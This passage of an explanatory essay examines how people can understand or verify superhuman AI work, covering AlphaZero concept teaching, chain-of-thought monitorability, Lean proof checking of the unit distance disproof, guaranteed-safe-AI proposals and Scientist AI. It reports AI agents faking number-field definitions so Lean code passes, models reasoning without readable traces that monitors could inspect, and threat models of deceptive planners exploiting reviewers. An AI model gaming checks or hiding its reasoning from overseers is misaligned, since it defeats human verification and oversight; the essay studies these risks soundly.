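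Most of the resulting directions were useless for teaching, because some represented things that players already knew and others fitted only a single position. The researchers therefore tested whether each one could be taught to an earlier version of AlphaZero, which chose the same move as the final version less than 20% of the time on the relevant positions. They trained the earlier version on examples of each concept and tested it on new ones. This eliminated 97.6% of the directions.

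To test for novelty, they took 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and as many from human games, and compared how well the activations from each set reconstructed each concept. They kept a concept only if the activations from AlphaZero's games were consistently better, which eliminated 27.1% of the remaining concepts. About 17 of every 1,000 candidates survived both tests.

Four grandmasters took part, one rated between 2600 and 2700 and the others between 2700 and 2800. Each first tried to solve four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred continuation, and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The percentages that Schut and colleagues report correspond to these scores:

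| Grandmaster | Solved before seeing AlphaZero's lines | Solved afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

Together, the four players solved 13 of 52 puzzles before seeing AlphaZero's lines and 24 of 52 afterwards. All four improved, but one of them by only a single puzzle. The later puzzles may have been easier, and no comparison group practised without seeing AlphaZero's lines. But the scores may also understate what the players learned, since they often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then chose a different one.

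Those notes are better evidence of understanding than the scores. In one puzzle, a grandmaster developed a bishop to its natural square, e3. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further, to g5, provoking Black into advancing a pawn to h6, before returning it to e3. The detour takes an extra move, but the advanced pawn leaves Black's king weaker, and in one line White can profitably give up the queen for a knight and a bishop a few moves later as a result. After seeing the analysis, the grandmaster wrote that the move "is clever as it provokes h6" and explained how White could use that pawn to open lines of attack. On this concept, the grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles before and two of the four afterwards.

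It did not always work. One grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in an early puzzle but not in a later one on the same concept, which involved taking space instead of winning back lost material. AlphaZero learned without rules of thumb such as bringing the king to safety early, and Schut and colleagues suspect that these rules hold human players back by narrowing the ideas they consider in a position.

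This is evidence that superhuman ideas are not always out of reach, even in a domain where AlphaZero was far ahead of any human. But the researchers had picked the ideas that were easiest to teach, at least to another machine, so the result doesn't show what share of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn. Grandmasters were also already familiar with provoking weaknesses and sacrificing queens; AlphaZero differed in combining them at moments when a human would not. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that new language might be necessary, but they left the concepts unnamed and relied on pupils good enough to generalise from examples. A club player would have to learn from the same puzzles, and might well learn nothing.

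### How people's Go changed

Go provides evidence on a much larger scale. In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (2023), Minkyu Shin, Jin Kim and colleagues analysed more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. For each move, they used a superhuman program to compare the player's chance of winning after that move with the chance after the program's own choice. Players began making significantly better decisions after superhuman programs appeared. They also more often played moves that nobody had played before, and these new moves became more strongly associated with good decisions.

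So professionals learned something from the machines. It is harder to say how much of it they understood, because a player who memorises the openings a program plays most often will also score better by this measure. The measure also comes from a program and partly rewards playing like one. Top players still don't understand all of the machines' moves.

The ring attack may be the clearest case of a person learning an idea from a machine in Go. Pelrine could not have won with it just by copying the attacking program's moves, since each game goes differently. The idea can be stated in one sentence: the player gets the opposing program to build a ring, then surrounds the ring. A program found the attack by a search that no human had carried out, but it is simple enough for amateurs to follow.

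### Looking inside the network

Teaching through examples requires good pupils and plenty of time. Interpretability researchers take a more direct approach by trying to find out what a network represents and how it uses those representations.

Their most common method, which Schut and colleagues adapted, requires people to label examples of a concept. Researchers then look for a direction in the activations that separates positions with the concept from positions without it. AlphaZero's network had such directions for many human concepts. In one late layer, directions learned from labelled positions ordered new positions correctly 99% of the time for the presence of a particular piece, 92% for strategic themes, and 76% for the concepts that Stockfish, another chess engine, uses in its evaluations. When the researchers then pushed the activations along the direction for a strategic theme,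 AlphaZero solved more puzzles on that theme. This is evidence that the network uses the concept, since a network can also contain information that it never uses.

The method starts from concepts that people can already label, so it works best on the concepts that least need explaining. A newly discovered direction is only a list of numbers until someone works out what it means. Schut and colleagues began to do this by mapping how their new concepts related to known ones. The concept in the bishop puzzle was linked most strongly to gaining space and to recapturing pieces. Those links are a useful hint, but they would not have led anyone to put the bishop on g5. The method may also miss concepts that do not lie along a straight direction.

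In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) propose coining new words where existing ones do not fit, so that people and machines can refer to each other's concepts. A good new word would be general enough to use in many contexts and precise enough to be informative. The researchers taught a language model one new word that controlled the length of its answers and another that made its answers more varied. People already understood length and variety, so this shows only that a model can learn a new word. The harder half of the proposal is for a person to learn a new concept from a model in the same way, and the experiment does not show that this is possible.

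In a third approach, the model does some of the teaching. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) describes a multi-turn conversation in which a language model works out what the user knows and uses this to help the user form a mental model of it. A good chess coach does much the same when she asks what the pupil would play, finds the mistaken assumption and explains from there. Unlike AlphaZero's puzzles, such a conversation could adapt to the club player.

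Kim and colleagues acknowledge three drawbacks. The conversation may be less complete than an inspection of the network. It also relies on the model's cooperation, which makes it less suitable for high-stakes situations in which the model might be deceptive. Finally, it is hard to evaluate because the person's answers are part of the procedure. If a user's understanding improves, the researcher has to work out how much of that was due to the model and how much to how quickly the user learns.

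It is uncertain whether any of this gets easier as models improve. Chris Olah, who helped found the effort to reverse-engineer neural networks, has conjectured that the difficulty rises and falls as models become more capable. In Evan Hubinger's 2019 account of Olah's views, very simple models are easy to interpret. More capable models pass through a stage of confused abstractions before reaching crisp ones that people can recognise. Beyond human ability, the abstractions become increasingly alien. AlphaZero fits the conjecture fairly well, since its network contains many concepts that chess players know and some that surprised grandmasters. But Olah's curve is a sketch, not a measurement, and it doesn't show how quickly the last stage sets in. Judging by the chess evidence, the first alien abstractions could be familiar ideas in an unfamiliar order.

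Most interpretability methods were designed for models that take one input and give one output. Zhu, Gandhi and Joshi (2026) find in *Interpreting Agentic Systems* that these methods have limitations when applied to agents, which take many steps, build on their own earlier decisions and behave differently as circumstances change. Even a correct explanation of a single step may do little to explain the agent's final result.

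Some researchers have begun to design explanations for AI agents rather than people. *Agentic-imodels* (2026) observes that interpretability research spent decades optimising for human readers, and describes tools that make models easier for agents to interpret. Its tests of interpretability also use language models, so it is unclear how well they measure what a person would understand. The paper leaves that question to future user studies. Such tools may well help machines analyse data, but they don't help the minister with the mosquitoes unless something turns the results back into terms she can use.

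### Reasoning that models write down

Language models have offered an easier way to inspect reasoning. Many write out a reasoning trace, the text a model produces while working towards an answer, and much of it is in ordinary language. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), Korbak, Balesni and colleagues called this a unique opportunity for safety, because people can read the trace for signs that a system intends to misbehave. They also warned that the opportunity might be fragile and asked developers to consider how their decisions would affect it.

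An ordinary language model does a fixed amount of computation for each word, or piece of a word, that it produces. Models write these traces because recording intermediate steps and reading them back lets them carry out longer calculations, much as a person uses paper for long multiplication. Someone who can do the multiplication in her head doesn't need the paper, and a model that can do a calculation without writing out the steps may likewise leave no readable record of how it did it.

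That is increasingly the case with models. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests them before release. In December, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that several of the properties that allow people to oversee AI systems were weakening. In the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some were weakening faster than they had expected.

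The change is easiest to see in mathematics. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems without written working that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best that any previously tested model had managed was about 6 minutes. (The minutes are an estimate of how hard the problems are for a person, not of how long the model took.)

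Lower perplexity appears to help models reason without written steps. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about what comes next. At a perplexity of 10, it is as unsure as if it had to choose among ten equally likely words. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that the lower the perplexity of a base model (the model after its initial training on text), the more the model could work out without writing. Some changes to the architecture had the same effect. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence of the link. Since lower perplexity is one of developers' main aims, they can make reasoning less visible without trying to. Mills (2026), in *AI models are becoming unknowable*, reports OpenAI's statement that Astra writes out its reasoning less often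 than earlier models and that this was unintentional. The company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects the difficulty to keep growing.

Long projects probably still leave plenty of writing behind, since designing a drug or planning a malaria campaign takes much longer than forty minutes of competition mathematics. Developers can also train models to produce informative traces. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra stage of training that rewards written reasoning for how much it reveals about the model's eventual answer. This helped in all three models tested whose traces had become less useful for oversight, and also in models whose traces had not been degraded. These are early results on test models, and OpenAI calls its own measures imperfect proxies. Still, the results suggest that the decline of readable reasoning depends partly on what developers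 choose to train for.

Even a full trace in plain English would leave some questions open. The reasons a model writes may not be the ones that determined its answer. A trace can also consist of clear sentences and still depend on a step such as "the second design looks more robust", with nothing further for a reader to examine. Written reasoning solves the problem of the forty pages that nobody has read, but it helps much less when the decisive step is a judgement like KataGo's.

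### Where explanation has worked

Explanation has gone furthest where people already had the concepts. Tic-tac-toe is fully understood, and researchers who analysed a small network trained on modular (clock-face) arithmetic could say exactly what it was doing because they knew the mathematics. Chess is less fully explained, but researchers have found some of a superhuman program's ideas and taught them to a few exceptional players, mostly by example. In Go, thousands of professional games show that people have learned from the programs, but nobody has put into words how the programs judge a whole board.

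Mathematics is a less clear case. A system that has to submit a proof must set out its argument in steps that others can go through. The proof is therefore a kind of explanation, even if the model found it without writing out its reasoning. How much a reader gets from it depends on how long the proof is and whether its ideas are new.

Agents that work on software for days at a time are further down, because the tools for looking inside them suit single answers better than long sequences of action, and because their written reasoning may be shrinking. At the bottom are plans for ecosystems, economies and other domains in which people do not know all the rules. No one has run an experiment like the one with the grandmasters in these domains, and it would be hard to do. A health minister who thinks she has understood the plan for the mosquitoes has no second river basin to try it on, whereas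 a grandmaster can test her understanding of AlphaZero's idea on a fresh puzzle within the hour.

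## Can a result be checked without being understood?

Some results come with a better test than a fresh chess puzzle, one that works even for someone who has understood nothing.

To find two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051, a person would probably try dividing by each prime in turn and succeed on the 23rd, which is 83. Checking that 83 times 97 is 8,051 takes one multiplication, whether the numbers came from a computer or a lucky guess. This difference in effort grows quickly as the numbers get larger. For a well-chosen 600-digit number, a computer can do the multiplication in a tiny fraction of a second, but finding the factors with the best publicly known methods for ordinary computers would take far longer than anyone could wait.

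Checking is this easy because the answer is an example, and one example is enough. Checking that something does not exist is harder. To confirm that 8,053 has no factors apart from itself and 1, she would have to try all 24 primes up to 89, and to confirm that a computer program has no security holes, she might have to consider every possible input. A proof can make such claims checkable too, by replacing the search with a finite list of steps. A reader can check each step without knowing how anyone thought of it.

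### How a proof checker works

Lean is a programming language in which people or AI systems write mathematical statements and proofs precisely enough for a computer to check them. For example, an even number equals 2k for some whole number k, so a proof that its square is even has to supply a number that gives (2k)² when doubled. That number is 2k². Lean's kernel, the small program at its core, then only has to confirm that (2k)² equals 2 × 2k². A research proof may contain many thousands of such steps, and the kernel checks them all in the same way.

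Readers have to trust a few things, including Lean's kernel and its axioms, but not the author of the proof. The kernel is small enough for experts to read, and other people have rewritten it independently, so one version can check another. The axioms are the statements that Lean accepts without proof. Ordinary mathematics in Lean uses three standard ones, and a simple command lists any others that a proof depends on. Lean also shows a warning if the author has marked a gap in the proof with the word "sorry".

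The last thing is the statement itself, including its definitions. Soltani Moakhar, Gholami and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond the Library* that no machine can verify that a formal statement matches the original, because the original is in ordinary language. Their system, Theo, translates research papers into Lean and looks for mismatches indirectly. One AI model translates the Lean statement back into English without seeing the original, and another compares that translation with the original. Theo also tries to prove familiar facts about each new definition, much as a programmer tests a new function on cases with known answers. These methods catch mistakes, but the researchers still asked human experts to review the results.

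### The unit distance disproof

The events of May 2026 show how people and machines divide this work in practice. They concern a question the mathematician Paul Erdős asked in 1946: among n points in a plane, how many pairs can be exactly one unit apart?

Points spaced along a line give n − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2n. Erdős did better by shrinking the grid. If neighbouring points are one fifth of a unit apart, each point well inside the grid has 12 others at a distance of exactly 1, because there are 12 ways to write 25 as a sum of two squares (5² + 0², 3² + 4², and the versions with other orders and signs). A spacing of 1/√325 gives 24. By choosing the spacing well, Erdős obtained about

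n^(1 + c/log log n)

pairs, where c is a constant. Since log log n grows without limit, the extra part of the exponent shrinks towards zero. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do essentially better, and most experts believed him for almost 80 years.

On 20 May, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its internal models had disproved the conjecture. The model proved that for some fixed δ greater than zero, and for infinitely many values of n, there are arrangements with at least n^(1 + δ) unit distances. OpenAI had not built the model for mathematics and had given it the problem as part of a collection of Erdős's questions.

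People had to check the argument because nobody could check this result by drawing the points and counting. Will Sawin of Princeton soon showed that δ can be 0.014. Even with that value, the number of unit distances per point rises tenfold only when the number of points grows by a factor of about 10^71.

The construction starts from Erdős's grid, whose points correspond to the numbers a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. The model replaced these with richer number systems, in which each number has many complex coordinates and the numbers form a regular lattice in a space of many dimensions. It looked for systems with a large set of steps that have length 1 in every coordinate. The construction then takes all the lattice points inside a large box and keeps only one of their complex coordinates, which places them in a plane. Each of those steps is still one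 unit long, so every point well inside the box has many neighbours at distance 1. To make the set of steps grow fast enough as the number of coordinates rises, the model used infinite class field towers, which are endless sequences of number systems that number theorists had studied since the 1960s for other reasons.

Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026) explain in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* how people had missed this. The natural way to generalise Erdős's grid is to pick one richer number system and let the points spread out. Sawin shows that this gives Erdős's own bound whichever system one picks, so it gives no hint that changing the system could help. The model instead kept the box the same size and added coordinates. Jacob Tsimerman had also thought of doing this when he briefly tried to build a counterexample, but such constructions are hard to control and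 often fail.

### What the nine mathematicians did

OpenAI asked Daniel Litt to check the proof because he knew about class field towers, and he writes that he was soon convinced. He and eight others then wrote their own version. The model's proof relied on several prime numbers at once, which required a delicate balance. After reading it, Sawin saw that one prime was enough.

The shorter proof shows that the tower is endless by showing that a certain group of symmetries is infinite. By a theorem of Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich, a finite group of this type with d generators and r relations between them must satisfy d² < 4r. The mathematicians chose their primes so that d is 5 and r is at most 6. Then d² is 25 and 4r is at most 24, so the group must be infinite.

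So the disproof became understandable as well as checkable, at least to people with the right training. Victor Wang estimates that a reader needs a semester or two of graduate algebraic number theory to follow the proof. Tim Gowers, a Fields Medalist, writes that he lacks the background to assess it in detail, yet he would have recommended it to the leading journal *Annals of Mathematics* without hesitation. He was relying on colleagues, as mathematicians often do.

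Wang suspects that a somewhat longer argument would have caused trouble, because fewer people would have put in the time. Another of the nine, Melanie Matchett Wood, warns that it will often be easier for AI to convince people that it has a proof than to find a correct one, and that mathematicians are not ready for this. Some evidence supports her warning. *LeanMarathon* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that when Google DeepMind ran a model on hundreds of Erdős problems, experts found only 6.5% of 200 candidate solutions "meaningfully correct". Most of the others were wrong, and some were valid but did not answer the question that Erdős had meant to ask. A machine that could rule out the wrong proofs would save experts much of the work of finding the 13 good ones.

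### Two attempts to put it into Lean

Zhang and colleagues built such a machine, a team of AI agents that translates research papers into Lean. It proved all seven target theorems from two recent papers on other Erdős problems and repaired a gap it found in one of the published proofs, but it failed on the unit distance disproof.

Lean's main library, Mathlib, contained almost none of the number theory that the disproof needs, and the agents were not allowed to assume it, so they faked it. They represented a number field, one of the richer number systems in the proof, by a dummy record with no real content, and filled in the key step with placeholder values. The code type-checked, meaning Lean found no error in it, but it proved nothing about number fields.

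This was less dangerous than it sounds. The later, geometric steps needed actual number fields, so the run stalled before reaching the theorem about points in a plane. An author can prove many true but useless facts about an empty definition, but cannot use them to prove a faithfully stated theorem about something else. The danger would have been much greater if the empty definition had been part of the final statement.

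A company called Logical Intelligence got much further. Its *Aleph Prover Formalized Planar Unit Problem Disprove* (2026), dated eight days after OpenAI's announcement, describes a Lean proof of 33,087 lines. The proof assumes two theorems: the Golod–Shafarevich inequality and a bound by Shafarevich on the number of relations. The company's system began with about 30 such assumptions and eliminated the rest. Lean therefore confirmed only that if these two theorems hold as written, the conjecture is false.

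Both theorems have been in textbooks for decades, but the mathematician Kevin Buzzard found errors in how the first version stated them. The kernel could not have caught these errors, because a misstated theorem may be false, and a valid proof can reach almost any conclusion from a false assumption. After the system corrected the errors, people still had to confirm that the problem statement and the two hypotheses were faithful to the originals. Two independent kernels checked everything else. A separate formalisation by Soltani Moakhar and colleagues rests on the same two theorems. By July 2026, *Erdos90* by plby also contained a formal Lean proof of OpenAI's counterexample.

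### A correct proof of the wrong statement

A small detail in a statement can change what its proof establishes. Morrison, in *Erdős's unit-distance conjecture is false*, set out the disproof as a challenge for AI provers and noted that "distance" there means ordinary straight-line distance. For plain pairs of numbers, Mathlib instead defines distance as the larger of the horizontal and vertical gaps, which would make the problem trivial. If 50 points lie on a short vertical line and another 50 on a matching line one unit to the right, every point on the left is at distance 1 from every point on the right, which makes 2,500 pairs from 100 points. Lean would accept a short, valid proof that Erdős was wrong, but the proof would not address the question he asked.

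Zhang and colleagues ran into several traps like this. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, but Mathlib has to assign every infinite sum a value, and it assigns 0 to sums like this one. The statement "this sum is at most 1" is therefore a theorem in Lean. One of the team's target statements had this defect, so its bound held even for sums with no finite value. A human reader would have assumed that the sum was finite. One of the agents noticed the problem, and the system added the missing condition.

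Sometimes an informal claim has more than one faithful formal statement. Erdős's original conjecture used a single constant C and held that the number of unit distances never exceeds n^(1 + C/log log n) once n is large. Levent Alpöge found a one-page disproof of this statement, and *The uniform-constant Erdős unit-distance conjecture is false* gives a complete Lean proof of his result using only the three standard axioms. But exceeding Erdős's bound for every C is a weaker result than OpenAI's, which raises the exponent above 1 by a fixed amount. Someone who asks whether a machine has fully checked "the disproof of the unit distance conjecture" therefore needs to specify which result they mean.

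The choice of statement matters just as much in the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a million dollars each. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution, which the European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) calls a milestone in the history of mathematics. The official problem concerns the equations of fluid flow, and mathematicians can settle it either by proving that a smooth flow stays smooth forever when no outside force acts on it, or by finding a smooth flow that breaks down. In the second case, the rules allow a smooth outside force. A breakdown that depended on such a force would meet the official specification, and a kernel could confirm the proof. But the proof would leave open what a fluid does without an outside force, and a kernel cannot check whether that was the question people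 cared about.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Engineers use proofs too. For example, engineers checking a controller for temporary traffic lights at each end of some roadworks might specify that the two ends must never show green together, and assume that each lamp shows whatever colour the controller sends it. A program can then go through every state of the controller and prove that it meets the specification. The proof does not cover a lamp that sticks on green, because the engineers assumed that lamps work. A controller that keeps both ends red for ever would also pass, because the specification does not require either end to turn green.

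*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, published in 2024 by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, proposes this approach for powerful AI systems. It calls for a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect everything outside it, and a specification of which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or at least puts a limit on the probability that it will not. People could audit that proof without trusting the AI system or understanding how it arrived at its plan.

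In the minister's mosquito case, a verifier might prove that the engineered gene will disappear within 20 generations if the insects mate and migrate according to certain equations. Ecologists would have to determine whether the mosquitoes in her river basin do so, and a better verifier would not help them. The software engineer Andrew Dickson makes a general version of this objection in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). He argues that proofs are about symbols, and that for the threats that worry people most, such as engineered diseases, nobody has an accurate enough model of the biology or could measure the starting conditions well enough to use one.

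Supporters reply that the model need not be exact. It can include a margin for what people do not know and cover only a narrow task, such as running part of an electricity grid. A monitor can also hand control to a simpler, well-tested system when events depart from the model. This is a good answer where engineers already have reliable equations, but it does not help much with a river basin. A margin wide enough to cover everything the ecologists are unsure of would probably make it impossible to prove any plan safe.

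Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency committed £59 million to a programme on these lines, called Safeguarded AI. The clearest progress since has been in producing the proofs. Zhang and colleagues' three successful runs proved 258 lemmas and theorems in total and cost from $189 to $624 each at the model's list prices. Theo proved all 32 problems in a random sample from the Putnam, a hard competition for undergraduates, at about $5 a problem. Its developers also put the main results of seven research papers into Lean. Work like this used to take skilled people months or years. But mathematicians had already written the specifications, and pure mathematics needs no world model. As proofs get cheaper, specifications and world models become the bottleneck.

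### Can people check a plan for the world?

Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks checking will fail where it matters most. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone, he considers using a powerful AI only to produce a plan, which people would inspect before carrying it out. The plan would have to prevent anyone from later building an AI that destroys the world.

Yudkowsky argues that such a plan must depend on something people do not know, or they could have made it themselves. Its effects would also pass through the whole world, which people only partly understand. So they could not work out all the results by reading the plan, especially if its author has strong cognitive uncontainability and wants to deceive them. He concludes that no output is both checkable by people and powerful enough to do the job.

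Paul Christiano, who led work on alignment at OpenAI before founding the Alignment Research Center, answered within weeks in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. He agrees with much of the list but considers this claim probably wrong and clearly overconfident. In his experience, in almost every field of research and development, checking a result is much easier than finding it. He also rejects the idea that one decisive act has to save the world. He thinks AI systems could reduce the danger through many smaller contributions, including alignment research, which people could evaluate as it was produced.

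The two men disagree about many other things too, but this argument depends on whether people can reliably judge work they could not have produced when no formal test exists. If they can, they could accept good alignment research from a machine smarter than they are and use it to build more trustworthy systems, without ever having to approve a single vast plan just from reading it. If they cannot, dividing the work into pieces does not help, because the research is as hard to check as the plan.

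The unit distance disproof shows that people can sometimes judge a solution they could not find. Mathematicians had failed to solve the problem for 80 years, yet Litt was soon satisfied with the solution. A proof is the most favourable case, but engineers can also usually judge a design they could not have invented, because they can build a prototype and see whether it breaks. Much of what Christiano has in mind can be tested in a similar way, and in those cases his view seems the better one.

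It is less convincing when people are judging by how good something looks. A system rewarded for winning their approval is searching for weaknesses in their judgement, and the ring attack shows what such a search can find. A human reviewer could be as confidently wrong as KataGo was. Christiano also hopes that AI systems can help with the judging, for instance by debating one another. An alignment method that works on weaker systems may also fail on the first one strong enough to cause a catastrophe, and people could not learn from that failure by trying again. So the answer depends heavily on how much of the important work people can test in pieces before anything irreversible happens. The minister faces the difficulty Yudkowsky describes, though on a much smaller scale than securing the world, because she can test the gene in a cage but can't test its effect on the basin before releasing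 the mosquitoes.

### Proof as a proxy

Some people think checking misses the point even in mathematics, where it works best. On 11 September 2026, 25 Fields medallists published a declaration. Tao (2026), one of the signatories, posted it on his blog in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. The signatories accept that AI can now solve major open problems, but they write that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for the real goal, conceptual understanding.

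The proxy used to work well because anyone who solved a famous problem had almost certainly found a new idea, which other mathematicians would then spend years discussing and simplifying until it was fit for a textbook. An AI system can produce the solution without that process. The signatories fear that a rapid supply of true-or-false answers could "destroy fertile ground", because the answers arrive without the ideas that used to accompany them and students lose the problems they would have learned from.

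The unit distance disproof fared better because nine people spent time on it. One of them, Thomas Bloom, gives a qualified yes when asking whether it taught mathematicians anything new about the problem. He says it shows that number theory has far more to do with such questions than anyone suspected, but it introduces no powerful new geometric tools like those a proof of the conjecture would probably have required. Nobody could have learned this just from a kernel accepting the proof. Lean proofs may eventually help people understand results too. Zhang and colleagues suggest translating them back into ordinary language at whatever level of detail a reader wants.

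Not every medallist agreed with the declaration. In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, Gowers (2026) replies that mathematicians have always differed in what they want. Some want to understand and treat problems as a means to that, while others, including him, lean towards wanting the problems solved and value understanding because it helps. He does not want to tell the second group that their temperament is wrong. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, adds in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026) that standards of understanding have changed before. The classification of finite simple groups runs to thousands of pages, more than any one person can fully absorb, and mathematicians have come to accept that.

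For most decisions outside mathematics, a reliable proxy would be much better than what people have now, which is often a fluent explanation and no test. Park proposes that when AI systems reason about something consequential, they should have to state the claims that the decision depends on in a formal language that a machine can check. Independent experts could then check each claim with their own tools, without relying on the system's own explanation. A scheduling system might have to prove that no other order of patients gives a shorter average wait, and the minister's advisers would receive the equations on which the gene's disappearance depends.

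Park concedes that a valid proof can rest on false premises, serve the wrong objective or answer a badly framed question. The hospital's schedule would pass the check and still put the woman with chest pains last. Many important claims, such as the claim that villagers will tolerate the mosquitoes, also have no formal version that anyone would accept. Checking takes expertise too, since someone has to know the subject well enough to tell whether the formal claim is the right one. But the requirement would force a system's developers to write down the premises. Logical Intelligence's proof lists the two theorems it assumes, and Buzzard could find the mistakes in them because they were written down.

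## What would a legible decision show?

Few real decisions come with a formal proof, but people can still ask what a proposal depends on. A legible decision structure shows what has to be true for the proposal to be the right choice. This is narrower than explaining why the proposal beat everything else the system considered, which could take as long as the search itself.

Piumsomboon does not work through an example of its four parts (constraints, trade-offs, counterfactuals and uncertainty), so the one below is invented.

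### A reservoir before spring

Suppose an AI system advises the manager of a mountain reservoir, who must decide in February whether to keep the water high or lower it before the snow melts. Keeping it high provides more electricity and irrigation but leaves no room for floodwater. The system searches thousands of release schedules and weather patterns, then recommends keeping the water high. Its display reduces the choice to four numbers, which combine the value of electricity, crops and flood damage in a single unit.

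| | Normal spring | Wet spring |
|---|---|---|
| High water | 100 | −300 |
| Low water | 40 | 20 |

If p is the probability of a wet spring, the average results are

high water: 100(1 − p) − 300p = 100 − 400p

low water: 40(1 − p) + 20p = 40 − 20p.

High water is better only when 100 − 400p is greater than 40 − 20p, so p, the chance of a wet spring, must be below 60/380, or about 0.158. The system assumes p is 0.10, which gives 60 for high water and 38 for low. The manager has not followed the search, but she can see that the system's recommendation holds only if the chance of a wet spring is below about one in six.

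*Constraints* are the limits that rule options out. The dam's gates release water slowly, so the manager must decide before the April forecast. If she could wait for it and it were perfect, she would get 100 in a normal spring and 20 in a wet one. At a p of 0.10 that averages 92, which is 32 more than the system's recommendation would average. Faster gates might therefore be better than either option in the table, but a display that only compared high water with low would not show her this.

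*Trade-offs* are what a choice gives up to gain something else. Compared with low water, high water gains 60 in a normal spring and loses 320 in a wet one. The −300 also contains a trade-off, because someone had to decide how many flooded homes are worth a season's electricity. The power company and the farmers receive most of the benefit, while people downstream bear most of the risk. Piumsomboon wants systems to show such conflicts and let users change the weights, instead of combining everything into one opaque score. With p at 0.10, low water becomes the better choice once a flood costs more than 520. The manager can then ask whether 300 is a fair figure for the homes downstream and, if not, whether a fairer one would be above 520.

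*Counterfactuals* describe what would follow if something were different. The thresholds of 0.158 and 520 are both counterfactuals, since each marks where the recommendation would change. If two hydrologists disagree about whether p is 0.05 or 0.10, the manager can use the thresholds to see that high water is better either way, and doesn't need to settle the argument.

*Uncertainty* has two levels. A p of 0.10 expresses uncertainty about the weather, but the manager also needs to know how much to trust the 0.10. The number would look the same on the screen whether it came from a century of records or from a guess.

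### An adviser and a scientist

The Advisor role in Piumsomboon's framework is designed to present this kind of structure. The Advisor sets out several options with their consequences side by side, and users can ask "why" and "what if". They can also edit the goals, weights and constraints, request alternatives, or decline a line of reasoning. The system has to show where its data came from and what it cannot determine. It can also remind people of their earlier priorities, for example by pointing out that the manager said last year that no home should flood. In one of Piumsomboon's illustrations, an emergency doctor sees a branching tree of treatments with bands of uncertainty, and labels distinguish the AI's prognosis from what the attending physician has entered.

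Piumsomboon also suggests testing the result by checking whether users can tell an evaluator what the system influenced, why, and how to undo it, and whether they can then find the controls to do so. This is a better test than asking whether they found the display helpful. But the framework only describes how people and the system interact. Engineers have to work out the internal design, and an Advisor would be no use to the manager if the system behind it could not report what its recommendation depended on.

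Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, propose a system that might be able to. They call it Scientist AI. It would explain and predict the world without pursuing goals in it. One part would generate theories to explain the data, and another would answer questions by averaging the theories' predictions. Each theory's weight follows Bayes' rule:

weight ∝ (prior probability of the theory) × (probability of the data if the theory is true).

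The prior halves with each additional bit needed to state the theory. If two theories fit the data equally well and one is 10 bits longer, the longer one gets 1/1,024 of the other's weight.

The averaging is meant to prevent overconfidence. Ordinary training can leave a system committed to one explanation when another fits the data just as well, which is dangerous if only the neglected explanation predicts harm. Suppose the reservoir system's 0.10 is an average over two theories. Under the first, springs continue as before and the chance of a wet one is 0.05. Under the second, a warming climate has changed the pattern and the chance is 0.25. Weighting the theories at 75% and 25% gives 0.10. High water averages 80 and low water 39 under the familiar theory, compared with 0 and 35 under the warming theory. The recommendation would change if the warming theory's weight rose above about 54%.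 The manager can ask a climatologist how likely the warming theory is, which makes this breakdown more useful to her than the 0.10 alone.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer version of the design. Its "Predictor" takes a statement in ordinary language and returns the probability that it is true. *The Case for Scientist AI*, from LawZero, the nonprofit Bengio founded to develop the idea, gives the example of rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030, with an output of 0.05. The training data would separate facts from claims. A measured temperature goes in as a fact, but a newspaper's prediction of a flood goes in only as the fact that the newspaper made it. The Predictor must then estimate how likely the prediction is to be true, rather than repeat it just because people often write such things.

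For harder questions, an "Explainer" proposes intermediate statements relevant to the answer, and the Predictor estimates how likely each one is. The system can return these statements with its answer, like a sketch of a proof. For the reservoir, they might include "The snow above the dam holds more water than usual" and "Warm rain will fall on it in April". The manager could dispute either one. An ordinary reasoning trace also contains intermediate statements, but the model doesn't have to give each a probability or make those probabilities consistent.

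So far this is a design with a mathematical argument about its safety. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) acknowledges that the argument rests on assumptions and that the experiments to test them are still proposals. The argument addresses the danger that the Predictor develops hidden goals, but not mistakes it makes without them. The paper also sets requirements for separating facts from claims but gives no finished method, and separating them in real documents could be hard.

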